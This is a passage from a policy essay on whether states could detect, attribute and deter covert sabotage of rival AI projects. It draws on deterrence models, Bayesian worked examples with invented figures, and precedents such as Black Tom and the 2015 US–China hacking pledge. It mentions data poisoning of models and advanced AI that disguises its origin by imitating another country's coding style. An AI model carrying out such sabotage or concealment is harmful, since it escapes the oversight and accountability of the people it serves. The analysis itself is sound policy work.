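The German member withdrew in March 1939. On 15 June the umpire, US Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts, found that Germany had presented false evidence in the earlier proceedings. He set that evidence aside and held Germany liable for Black Tom and for a January 1917 fire at a munitions plant in Kingsland, New Jersey. United Press Association's *Huge Damages*, a wire report of the time, said the ruling was believed to be the first in which an international tribunal had found a major power guilty of fraud. That October the commission awarded the claimants almost $50 million, including interest, over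 Germany's protest.

The claimants could prove their case because people who had worked for Germany eventually talked, and one of them had kept a document for 13 years. Germany had also accepted the tribunal in advance, and the claimants had no secrets to protect, since the wrecked railway terminal contained nothing useful to a competitor.

The delay came partly from the early assumption of negligence and partly from the war, since there was no tribunal until 1922. The claimants later spent almost nine years overturning a ruling based on false evidence. If an AI company's claim took as long to resolve, the model at issue would have been out of use for decades.

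The finding probably didn't convince anyone who needed convincing. Two Americans were left to decide the case, and Germany rejected the result. The claimants received money before Germany agreed to pay because the United States already held German assets. *1941* (2013) records that the Lehigh Valley Railroad got about $10 million from a fund of seized German property. Germany did not agree to settle its remaining debts until 1953, under a different government (New York Public Library, *New York on the Front Line*, 2015).

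### Who could investigate for both sides?

Several proposals would have someone other than the accuser investigate. The best known is *Stateless Attribution*, published in 2017 by RAND, an American research organisation. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues proposed a consortium of experts from universities, research groups and companies, with no governments as members. It would investigate major cyber incidents at the victim's request and publish its findings. CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* explains that the plan was partly a response to public distrust of official statements, even those of democratic governments.

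Under this plan, the AI company would decide whether to let the panel in and what to show it. The company could exclude experts with ties to competitors, and its government might forbid it to show sensitive code to foreigners. Either restriction would make the panel less credible abroad. China would be unlikely to accept a finding against it from a mostly American panel that had seen only what an American company selected. The University of Washington (2017), in its design for such a panel, recommended fair geographic representation, which would improve credibility but make access harder.

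Eichensehr, in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, doubts that a central body is worth the time needed to set it up. Security firms and other private groups already attribute attacks, often faster and in more detail than governments do. This argument is strong in cases of ordinary hacking, where firms can study the same malware independently, but weaker for sabotage of a training run, because an outside firm would need the same permission from the company as a central body would.

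The closest working model for attributing violations is the Investigation and Identification Team of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2018 the OPCW's member states voted, over Russia's opposition, to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in three attacks in March 2017.

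Syria refused to let investigators in, so they worked from witnesses, satellite images, munition fragments and samples that others had collected. Chemists could compare impurities in the sarin with samples from Syria's own stockpile, which the inspectorate held because Syria had declared the stockpile and given it up for destruction. A government behind the sabotage of an AI project would not hand over samples of its hacking tools, so investigators would seldom have anything as useful for comparison.

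In an AI case, the damaged system would belong to the victim, who might let investigators examine it. However, no treaty obliges AI developers to admit inspectors, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have accepted inspections in principle. Even with that treaty and a professional inspectorate, Syria and Russia rejected investigators' findings that Syria had used chemical weapons, though many other governments relied on those findings when they condemned Syria. An AI investigation might likewise persuade undecided governments, even if it did not persuade the culprit.

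The United Nations now has a permanent forum for cyber security, called the Global Mechanism, but it does not investigate incidents. At its first substantive session, on 20–24 July 2026, delegates debated threats, norms and law. Switzerland's delegate mentioned data poisoning and the manipulation of AI systems among the risks to discuss, and China's called for new norms on frontier AI models. *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAIIS, reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements. Many other delegates wanted states to carry out the existing norms first. The forum's two working groups were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December.

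EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) points out that the forum decides by consensus, which in effect gives every state a veto. A state accused of sabotage could therefore block the creation of an investigator or any finding against itself. Governments have already used a similar power to exclude 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. A single objection was enough, and the objecting state did not have to give a reason. A victim could still use the forum's directory of official contacts to put questions to the suspected government.

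Two states that exchange no-sabotage pledges could avoid the UN veto by agreeing on an investigator at the same time. They could name a panel with one member each and a chair from a third country, and settle beforehand what a developer must show it and what it may publish. Neither side would yet know whether it would be the accuser or the accused, so both would have some reason to choose fair terms. But the United States had leverage over Germany in their Mixed Claims Commission, because Germany had lost a war and the United States held German property. If the United States and China set up a panel and one member walked out, as the German commissioner did in 1939, neither government would have comparable leverage over the other.

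## How sure should a state be before it accuses or retaliates?

Suppose a country's AI companies suffer 400 serious failures a year, and sabotage causes two of those failures. The figures in this example are invented. Companies have measured how often training runs fail, but nobody has measured how often states sabotage them.

Investigators looking into one failure find that part of a server's log is missing. Such gaps appear in 80 per cent of sabotage cases and 2 per cent of ordinary failures. Each year, that amounts to an average of 1.6 sabotage cases and about 8 ordinary failures, so only about one in six failures with a gap is sabotage. Finding the gap therefore raises the probability of sabotage from 0.5 per cent to about 17 per cent. An official who hears only the 80 per cent figure may wrongly conclude that sabotage is 80 per cent likely.

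The investigators then learn that someone logged in from an unfamiliar address just before the failure. Such a login occurs in 50 per cent of sabotage cases and 1 per cent of ordinary failures. If the login and the gap are independent signs, finding both raises the probability of sabotage to about 91 per cent.

| Failures in an average year | Sabotage | Ordinary | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
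| All serious failures | 2 | 398 | 0.5% |
| With a gap in the log | 1.6 | 7.96 | 17% |
| With a gap and an unfamiliar login | 0.8 | 0.08 | 91% |

If there is a 91 per cent chance that this failure was sabotage, and the country's main rival is behind 70 per cent of the sabotage against it, the chance that the rival caused the failure is 0.91 × 0.7, or about 64 per cent. The chance that the rival did not cause it is more than one in three.

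The answer also depends heavily on the guess that sabotage happens twice a year. If it happens once in five years, the same two signs imply only a 50 per cent chance of sabotage and a 35 per cent chance that the rival is guilty.

### When the signs mislead

The signs are not independent if they can share an innocent cause. An engineer making an emergency repair from a hotel might log in from a new address, then restart a server and lose part of its log. Suppose the unfamiliar login appears in 20 per cent of the ordinary failures that leave a gap in the log, rather than 1 per cent. The probability of sabotage then falls from 91 per cent to 33, and the probability that the rival did it is 23 per cent. If the login appears in half of those failures, it is not evidence of sabotage, and the probability stays at 17 per cent.

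Someone may also have planted the signs of sabotage. An engineer might do so to disguise a blunder as an attack, or a third country might do so to start a quarrel. If this happens in just one in 1,000 ordinary failures, the probability of sabotage falls to 63 per cent, and the probability that the rival is guilty falls to 44 per cent.

Planted evidence can make a state more certain that it was attacked but less certain who did it. Suppose investigators start with a 70 per cent chance that a rival is behind any sabotage. They then find a hacking tool that the rival is known to use, which proves that somebody broke in to do harm. If the rival carelessly leaves the tool behind in 10 per cent of its operations, while other saboteurs plant it in 50 per cent of theirs, the chance that the rival is guilty falls to 32 per cent.

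### What each mistake costs

A false alarm may do little harm if it ends in an internal inquiry. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the hackers were working for the party's own Michigan branch, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*). Retaliating over an accident does far more harm. The accused government knows it did nothing, so it may see the accusation as a pretext and treat the retaliation as the first breach of the pledge.

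If a state fails to detect sabotage, the saboteur stays in place and the project's losses grow while the sabotage continues. The state can still accuse the saboteur if evidence turns up later, but it can't undo a retaliation.

Misidentification is usually the worst of the three errors because the victim makes an enemy of an innocent government while the real saboteur carries on. The United States came close to this in 1998, when it discovered intruders in its military networks while preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, investigators suspected Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and his co-authors, the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

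How certain a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If acting against the guilty party brings a gain g, and acting against an innocent one does harm h, acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above

h / (g + h).

Suppose that privately asking the rival for an explanation does a tenth as much harm if the rival is innocent as it does good if the rival is guilty. The government should then ask if guilt is more than about 9 per cent likely. If a public accusation would do as much harm in the first case as good in the second, the threshold is 50 per cent. If retaliation would do four times as much harm as good, it is 80 per cent. On these invented figures, the gap in the log is enough by itself to justify a private question, because it makes guilt about 12 per cent likely. Both signs together justify an accusation but not retaliation. If they may share an innocent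 cause, the government should only ask privately.

The harm from mistaken retaliation is hard to estimate. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI lie, or how much an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict.

Allies can reduce the risk of error by voting on whether to retaliate, provided each reaches its own judgement independently. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026), a researcher at Norway's defence research establishment, models such a coalition. Take four members, each of whom votes to retaliate 70 per cent of the time when the suspect is guilty and 10 per cent of the time when it is innocent. If three votes are needed, the coalition retaliates against a guilty suspect 65 per cent of the time and an innocent one only 0.4 per cent of the time. But this assumes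 the votes are independent, which Aambø calls highly unlikely because allies share intelligence and influence one another.

### A false alarm at Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025, websites around the world stopped loading because of a failure at Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many of them. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains why the company's engineers first suspected an attack. The network kept failing and recovering, which was very unusual for an internal fault. The company's status page also went down, even though it runs on outside systems, so some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both. They also knew of a recent series of very large online attacks.

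In fact, someone at Cloudflare had changed the permissions on a database at 11:05. The change more than doubled the size of a file the company uses to recognise automated visitors, which crashed the software that reads it. The database produced a new version of the file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, which explains the repeated recoveries. The status page had failed by coincidence.

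The errors began at about 11:20, and by 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was to blame, so the false alarm lasted a little over two hours at most. By 14:30 they had replaced the file and restored most traffic. The company had all the relevant records and could test its explanation by putting back an older file and watching the network recover. A company with a stalled training run might need weeks for a comparable test.

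### How one aggressive suspect protects the others

The threshold above assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed. But saboteurs who know how a victim decides whom to punish can exploit that. Baliga and his co-authors therefore model a defender and several possible attackers who anticipate one another's choices.

At most one attacker at a time gets a chance to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a noisy signal, which is all the evidence it has about whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The signal may look normal after an attack, suggest an attack when there was none, or point to the wrong suspect. The defender punishes a suspect only if it is sure enough that the suspect is guilty.

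An attacker considers how much an attack would add to its risk of punishment. If x is its gain, measured as a share of what punishment would cost it, it attacks when

x > (chance of punishment if it attacks) − (chance of punishment if nobody attacks).

The defender's mistakes make attacks more tempting. If a suspect faces a 50 per cent chance of punishment after attacking and a 30 per cent chance when nothing has happened, attacking raises its risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points.

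In equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The defender's suspicions match how often each suspect attacks, and each suspect does what is best for itself given those suspicions. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium.

They also find that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. If five governments are equally likely to attack and an attack leaves no clue to its source, each is 20 per cent likely to be guilty. If one of them becomes six times as active, it is 60 per cent likely to be guilty and each of the others only 10 per cent. The defender is then less willing to punish the others, so they attack more often. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) quotes Baliga as saying that once Americans expect Russian hacking, "anybody can hack us and we would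 think it's likely Russia".

The increase has a limit, because how guilty each suspect looks depends on how often it attacks compared with the others. If all five doubled their attacks, none would look less guilty than before.

This model fits a contest with two main rivals and many minor suspects better than a single-attacker model does. A victim that blames its main rival for everything helps smaller states and criminal gangs escape blame. If the rival starts to keep its pledge, the 70 per cent figure should fall, and a victim that keeps using the old figure will suspect the others too little.

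Some of the model's assumptions fit an AI race less well. Attackers in the model don't care whether someone else is punished, but a third country that is behind in the race could gain if the two leaders damaged each other, which gives it an additional reason to frame one of them. The model also treats attackers and defender as separate, whereas each leading state could be both.

### When better detection backfires

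Baliga and his co-authors find that some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence. These include having fewer false alarms, and detecting more attacks if the defender can correctly identify who carried them out or if the new detections are no harder to attribute than the old ones. But a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without being able to punish the culprit, because the unsolved case makes the defender less sure who is behind other attacks.

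For the same reason, detecting more attacks of unclear origin can weaken deterrence. They illustrate this with an example in which Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, and Iran punishes a suspect only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. At first, Israel attacks in 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 per cent. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Israeli and half look Saudi. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran can therefore be 76 per cent sure that Israel did it, which is just enough to punish Israel. Iran can be certain who carried out an attack that looks Saudi, because no Israeli attack does.

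Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look like Saudi attacks. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38 per cent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then begins to attack at every opportunity, and some of the extra attacks look Israeli. Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel falls to about 62 per cent, so Iran stops punishing Israel as well. In the new equilibrium, both countries attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates, although it detects more attacks than before.

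This problem could arise if an AI company installed monitoring that revealed many more suspicious changes to its code but not who had made them. The government would then know of more incidents but be less sure who was responsible for any of them.

Looking for conclusive evidence can also backfire. In another of their examples, the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding the code proves that North Korea was responsible, but when it is missing, an apparent attack looks more like a false alarm and the United States becomes less willing to respond. North Korea then attacks in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

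These perverse results arise because the attackers know what the defender can detect. If a company keeps a new diagnostic method secret, it gets better evidence without changing the saboteur's calculations, but the method can't deter anyone while it stays secret.

A defender can do better by committing in advance to a rule for retaliation. The best rule doesn't always make the defender more aggressive. In one example, commitment raises the chance of retaliation after strong evidence from 50 to 75 per cent but lowers it after middling evidence from 50 per cent to zero, because the threat deters so many attacks that middling evidence is more likely to be a false alarm.

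### When silence is better than blame

Even a victim that knows who attacked it may do better to say nothing. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) model a single attacker that may or may not be vulnerable. An attacker is vulnerable if the victim's blame can hurt it. The victim gains g by blaming a vulnerable attacker and loses C by blaming an invulnerable one, perhaps because it looks weak or invites a counter-attack. It loses n by staying silent, for example through public anger at the government's inaction.

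If the victim thinks the attacker is vulnerable with probability v, it can expect v × g − (1 − v) × C from blaming it and −n from silence. Blame is therefore the better choice when

v > (C − n) / (g + C).

In an invented example, the victim gains 6 from blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses 10 from blaming an invulnerable one and loses 2 from staying silent. It should speak out only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the attacker is vulnerable. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 6, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

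A victim that knows its attacker is invulnerable should stay silent if blaming the attacker would leave it worse off than silence. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel when Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no good way to respond. The model also implies that better attribution alone seldom helps a victim, because identifying an attacker doesn't make it vulnerable.

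Two leading AI states would probably be vulnerable to each other, since each has an AI project to lose. Silence makes more sense when the attacker is a criminal gang or a small state with no such project. But the model has only one possible attacker, so it leaves out the risk of blaming the wrong suspect. Suppose the victim is 64 per cent sure that its rival is guilty and thinks a guilty rival would be vulnerable 60 per cent of the time. Blame would then succeed only about 38 per cent of the time, which is above the 25 per cent threshold but below the 50 per cent one. This calculation assumes that blaming an innocent rival is no worse than blaming an invulnerable one, and it may well be worse.

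Edwards and his co-authors consider how a third party or an accident could end a peace between two states. The victim blames the other state, which regards the blame as an attack and responds. When there are many minor suspects, more people could start such a quarrel. Staying silent may also harm the victim more than the model assumes, because other potential saboteurs may conclude that the victim can't identify them.

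### Announcing the ability to retaliate

A government might hope to avoid these choices by warning that it can retaliate hard, but demonstrating a cyber weapon would often let the target fix the secret software flaw that the weapon depends on. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, therefore study announcements that take no effort to make and that nobody can check. In their model, the defender is either strong or weak and has only imperfect evidence about whether the one possible attacker has struck.

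Announcements can't always be honest, because if attackers believed them, a weak defender could gain by claiming to be strong. But they can be partly informative if a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one bluffs only some of the time. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), an earlier version of the article, gives an example in which such announcements reduce the probability of attack from 77.2 to 71.5 per cent.

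Attacks never stop completely in the model. If they did, every apparent attack would be a false alarm and the defender would have no reason to retaliate, which would make it safe to attack again.

In another of their examples, announcements raise the probability of attack from 26.0 to 72.9 per cent but still leave the defender slightly better off. This is because the defender punishes an innocent party less often, and more of the attacks come when the defender is strong enough to benefit from retaliating. But the example assumes that retaliating against the real attacker makes up for 70 to 90 per cent of the damage. Retaliation would not give an AI company back its lost months of training, although delaying the rival by the same amount might restore the balance between them.

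When there are many suspects, a single announced threat of retaliation has to deter them all. A rival with its own data centres may take the threat seriously, but a gang with little to lose may not. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that declaring AI assets strategic could show adversaries how valuable and vulnerable those assets are.

Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that all three models assume everyone knows who the possible attackers are. Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, asks when striking a known enemy is still the right advice if unknown parties might intervene. In one example, striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance of such intervention is at most 44.5 per cent over a short period, and 3.9 per cent over a very long one. These percentages don't apply to AI sabotage, because Dam's model concerns survival and striking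 first rather than punishing a past attack. But a government's list of suspects is likely to be incomplete too, and might well leave out someone working alone, like Pliny the Liberator.

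## Why does a pledge alone do little to deter covert sabotage?

A government that is thinking of sabotaging a rival's AI project will weigh what it could gain against what it expects to pay. It pays only if the victim notices the harm, rules out an accident, names the right state and then acts. Suppose the saboteur puts the chances of these four steps at 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. The chance of paying any penalty is

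0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105,

or about one in ten. To deter the saboteur, the penalty would have to be nearly ten times the gain.

Suppose that delaying the rival is worth 100 to the saboteur, and that it would lose 300 through sanctions and retaliation if caught. The expected penalty is then 0.105 × 300, or 31.5. If the embarrassment of breaking a public pledge adds 100 to that loss, the expected penalty rises to 42, which is still less than half the gain. The pledge increases the penalty, but it doesn't make the victim's engineers more likely to notice the harm or rule out a software bug, or the victim's intelligence service more likely to identify the culprit.

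Breaking the pledge might hurt the saboteur even if the victim's government does nothing, because a security firm could publish the evidence. If the saboteur loses the extra 100 whenever the victim identifies it correctly, the expected penalty is 52.5, still only about half the gain.

Better attribution alone would not be enough to deter sabotage. If the victim always named the right state, the chance of a penalty would rise from 0.105 to 0.15, and the penalty would still have to be almost seven times the gain from sabotage. It would help more if either of the steps with a probability of 0.5 became certain, which would double the chance of a penalty to 0.21.

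Deterrence depends on what the saboteur believes these chances to be. An intelligence service that trusts its own skill might put the chance of being noticed at 0.2, and the penalty would then have to be nearly 29 times the gain to deter it. The calculation also leaves out the risk of being punished for somebody else's sabotage. In models of imperfect attribution, this risk weakens deterrence further.

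The gain from sabotage may also be far larger than a few months' advantage. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that China would set American AI back by at least six months if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Delaney lists cyberattacks first among the likely methods, then unattributed sabotage, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut a data centre's cables. The 60 per cent is a personal judgement, but the reasoning is hard to dismiss. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will hardly worry about the embarrassment of breaking a pledge, and no penalty could be ten times as bad as what it already fears.

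### Once the culprit is known

The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote about the last of the four steps in *After Detection—What?*, a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Arms control experts were then mainly debating how to catch violations. Iklé argued that a government considering a violation also asks what will happen if it is caught. If it thinks it can talk the victim out of responding or tolerate the response, even near-certain detection won't deter it.

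Even when a violation is detected and attributed, other states may not punish it. In March 1935, Germany announced that it had an air force, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy than the treaty allowed. Britain knew Germany had broken the treaty, but chose to accommodate it because it preferred a limit on the German fleet to a confrontation.

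A government whose AI company has been sabotaged might hesitate for similar reasons. It may want to protect a trade deal, or the company may not want investors to know how easily someone got in. The pledge could increase this reluctance, because leaders who presented it as an achievement won't be eager to announce that it has failed. But a public promise also gives opposition politicians a reason to demand a response. It is hard to say in general which effect would be stronger.

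Governments sometimes keep an enemy's covert actions secret. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in the Korean War. American intelligence knew, partly because it had overheard Russian on the radio. The US government kept quiet because publicity would have created pressure to widen the war, and the Soviet government disguised its pilots for much the same reason.

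A pledge is supposed to add the embarrassment of a broken promise to the penalty for sabotage. If both sides keep the sabotage quiet, the saboteur avoids that embarrassment, though the victim may still retaliate in secret.

Carson and Allison Carnegie give a further reason for silence in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018). If a government publicises a breach, other states learn that breaches happen, and some may conclude that they would be foolish to keep the rule. A government that values the rule may therefore keep quiet about a violation to protect the rule. This matters less when a pledge has only two parties, but it would matter if Washington and Beijing hoped other countries would join.

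Rules can also lead states to hide their misconduct instead of ending it. Michael Poznansky argues in *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) that after 1945, when international law came to forbid intervention in other states' affairs, leaders who wanted to overthrow foreign governments often acted covertly to avoid being seen breaking the rule. A no-sabotage pledge could similarly discourage open attacks on data centres, while leading states that still wanted to do damage to put more effort into making it look accidental.

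### China's promise on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies. This is the closest precedent between the two leading AI powers for a no-sabotage pledge. Like such a pledge, it covered secret acts that a government could easily deny, though it concerned theft rather than sabotage and did not restrict ordinary spying on governments.

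In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), FireEye counted intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. Active intrusions fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Most of the decline came before the pledge, starting around the middle of 2014.

FireEye treated the pledge as one of several influences on Chinese hacking. Xi was reorganising the army and bringing its hackers under closer control, which probably meant less hacking for private profit. Security firms had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and in May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers. In the weeks before the summit, Washington also signalled that it was preparing sanctions over commercial hacking. China may have made the promise, and partly kept it, because of the threat of sanctions.

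Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and it described the remaining intrusions as more focused and still successful. If skilled civilian spies took over from careless soldiers, its count would have fallen faster than the actual theft. Judging a no-sabotage pledge by the number of suspicious failures would have the same problem.

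The evidence of early breaches was ambiguous too. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. The hackers might have been defying the promise, or they might not yet have received orders to stop.

A formal accusation took more than three years. On 20 December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies in at least a dozen countries, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the campaign violated China's 2015 commitment. Britain and other allies also criticised China, which denied the charges. Neither man has stood trial. By then Washington had put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of commercial hacking,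 but it had many other complaints about Chinese trade. Beijing would find it difficult to work out how much of the punishment was for breaking the promise.

The 2015 promise is therefore modest evidence, at best, that pledges work. Hacking probably declined for a time, but the promise came with indictments, exposure and a threat of sanctions, so it does not show what a pledge would achieve alone.

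### India and Pakistan's nuclear sites

India and Pakistan have a pledge with a much better record. Their agreement of 31 December 1988 requires each to refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly, any action aimed at" damaging the other's nuclear installations. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) traces Pakistan's interest in such an agreement to June 1981, when Israeli jets bombed a reactor in Iraq.

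The words "encouraging" and "indirectly" would be useful in a no-sabotage pledge. Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, interprets them as covering attacks by proxies that a state encourages, but not attacks by militants acting on their own. Under this wording, the home state of the hacking gang in the earlier example would probably be in breach.

Every 1 January, India and Pakistan exchange lists of where their nuclear sites are. They did so for the 35th consecutive time in 2026, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), and Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) confirmed the exchange. The practice has continued through wars, crises and long periods without formal talks.

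The agreement's hardest recent test was the fighting of 7–10 May 2025, which the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the most significant crisis between India and Pakistan in several decades. The two countries struck each other's territory with aircraft and drones, but no nuclear facility was harmed, according to *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group in Washington.

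Whether India hit the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan reportedly stores nuclear material underground, remains in dispute. During the fighting, social media users claimed that it had, but India's head of air operations denied it. The International Atomic Energy Agency said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025).

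In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, gave a different explanation, reported in The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026). India had sent armed drones to circle the nearby city of Sargodha and look for radars. Chauhan suggested that one found no target, ran out of time and came down on the hills. Pakistan rejected this and said no sensitive site had been compromised.

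If Chauhan is right, India did not break the agreement, which forbids only action "aimed at" causing damage. Pakistan could confirm this only by learning where India had directed the drone to go. Pakistan's denial is also hard to interpret. It may be accurate, but a government would have good reason to deny damage to a secret nuclear store even if there had been some.

The agreement provides no way to check compliance. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete. Dalton thinks both lists almost certainly leave out sites that store nuclear weapons, since the two countries' armed forces depend on keeping those locations secret. Governments would probably leave their most sensitive AI projects off a similar list, even though rivals would most want to sabotage those projects.

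NTI's *Risky Business* attributes the agreement's survival to self-interest, since fallout from a damaged reactor could drift over the attacker's own territory. Bombing a reactor would also be unmistakable, whereas quietly slowing down a training run would produce no fallout and could go unnoticed. Akhtar and Neog write that both countries have faithfully observed the agreement. They can be confident about the yearly lists and the absence of air strikes, but nobody outside the two governments could be equally confident that neither has ever tried to tamper with the other's equipment.

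### Does sabotage need an author?

Writers on MAIM, a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, disagree about whether attribution matters. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. One is that a country under nuclear attack knows whom to strike back at. They doubt that a country attacked with advanced AI would know this, because the AI could imitate another country's coding style or operate in swarms with no obvious owner.

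Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. A state disrupts a rival's project because the project threatens it, not to retaliate for an attack. A developer who expects someone to sabotage a dangerous project has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur might be.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that sabotage works without attribution is a good answer to Wildeford and Delaney, but it is a problem for a pledge. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter states from building dangerous AI, and a saboteur can help do that anonymously. A no-sabotage pledge is supposed to deter the saboteur, who has little to fear while unidentified. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a state can get the benefit of breaking its pledge without the penalty.

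Attribution does matter for one part of their case. They say that if other communication fails, a state can use an early, limited act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But a company that mistakes the sabotage for a bug will fix its code and carry on, and one that blames the wrong country will think the warning came from there. A state can stay hidden if it only wants to cause delay, but to send a warning it has to let the victim know who was responsible, and so risks the penalty for breaking a pledge.

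The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to prevent the development of more advanced AI, doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can revert to an earlier checkpoint. In war games about superintelligence, the players representing the United States and China have often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept building AI, only more slowly. The essay acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and players in a game face no real consequences.

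MIRI's conditions for deterrence include that the deterring side can communicate its red line clearly and monitor whether anyone crosses it. A well-drafted pledge communicates the red line but makes monitoring no easier.

### What a pledge can still do

Judging by the war games, two states that sabotage each other both lose time and money, and neither gains a lasting lead, so both would be better off if both stopped. They can publicly pledge to stop, but each would still be tempted to continue in secret.

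A pledge also gives the victim a standard to cite. If Corn and Jensen are right that some data poisoning is lawful today, a government that exposed the poisoning could complain only of unfriendly behaviour. If its rival had pledged not to do this, it could say that the rival had broken a specific promise. Rosenstein made that argument in 2018, and allies could repeat it without first settling how international law applies to hacking.

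A pledge may also restrain a government's own agencies. Officials who receive a proposal for sabotage can ask whether it is consistent with their president's promise, and lawyers can refuse to approve it. This may help leaders who want fewer unauthorized operations. Some of the fall in Chinese hacking after 2014 probably came from Xi's tighter control over the army.

How much a pledge helps depends on who learns of a proposed operation. In the United States, the president must normally notify the intelligence committees of Congress within 48 hours of approving a covert action, and before it begins (Patell and Guest, 2026). In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members, or delay the notice and explain why later. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that these exceptions could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely, and suggests a fixed deadline for late notices.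 If Congress closed that gap, a pledge would give the committees a clear ground for objecting to an operation before it started. China has no independent legislature that could raise such objections.

Patell and Guest mainly propose that the United States promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. To the objection that this would be a favour to its adversaries, they reply that a frightened rival might start a war to stop American AI, so reassuring it would make Americans safer. The argument applies quite well to sabotage too. A country with many large data centres has a lot to lose if sabotage becomes normal, and if it sabotages others, it will find it harder to object when they respond in kind.

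Private assurances are weak evidence of a government's intentions because it loses nothing by giving them. A public promise is stronger evidence because breaking it could damage a leader's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Intentions can also change with a new leader. Breaking a pledge secretly is even easier because voters cannot punish a breach they don't know about.

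### What could go with a pledge

Several additions would make covert sabotage less attractive. They affect different parts of the saboteur's calculation:

| Addition | Noticing harm | Ruling out accident | Naming the right state | Acting | Saboteur's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Slightly higher | No change | Higher | No change | No change |
| Agreed record-keeping | Higher | Higher | Slightly higher | No change | No change |
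| Consultation before accusation | No change | Higher | Higher | Higher or lower | No change |
| Stated consequences | No change | No change | No change | Higher | No change |
| Better defences | Higher | Slightly higher | No change | No change | Lower |

As described so far, the planned channel between Washington and Beijing is for warnings about each side's own models. The policy adviser Fred Teng, quoted in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), called for emergency communication channels for use when someone attacks critical systems with AI. The two governments could widen the planned channel further to cover suspicious failures at AI projects.

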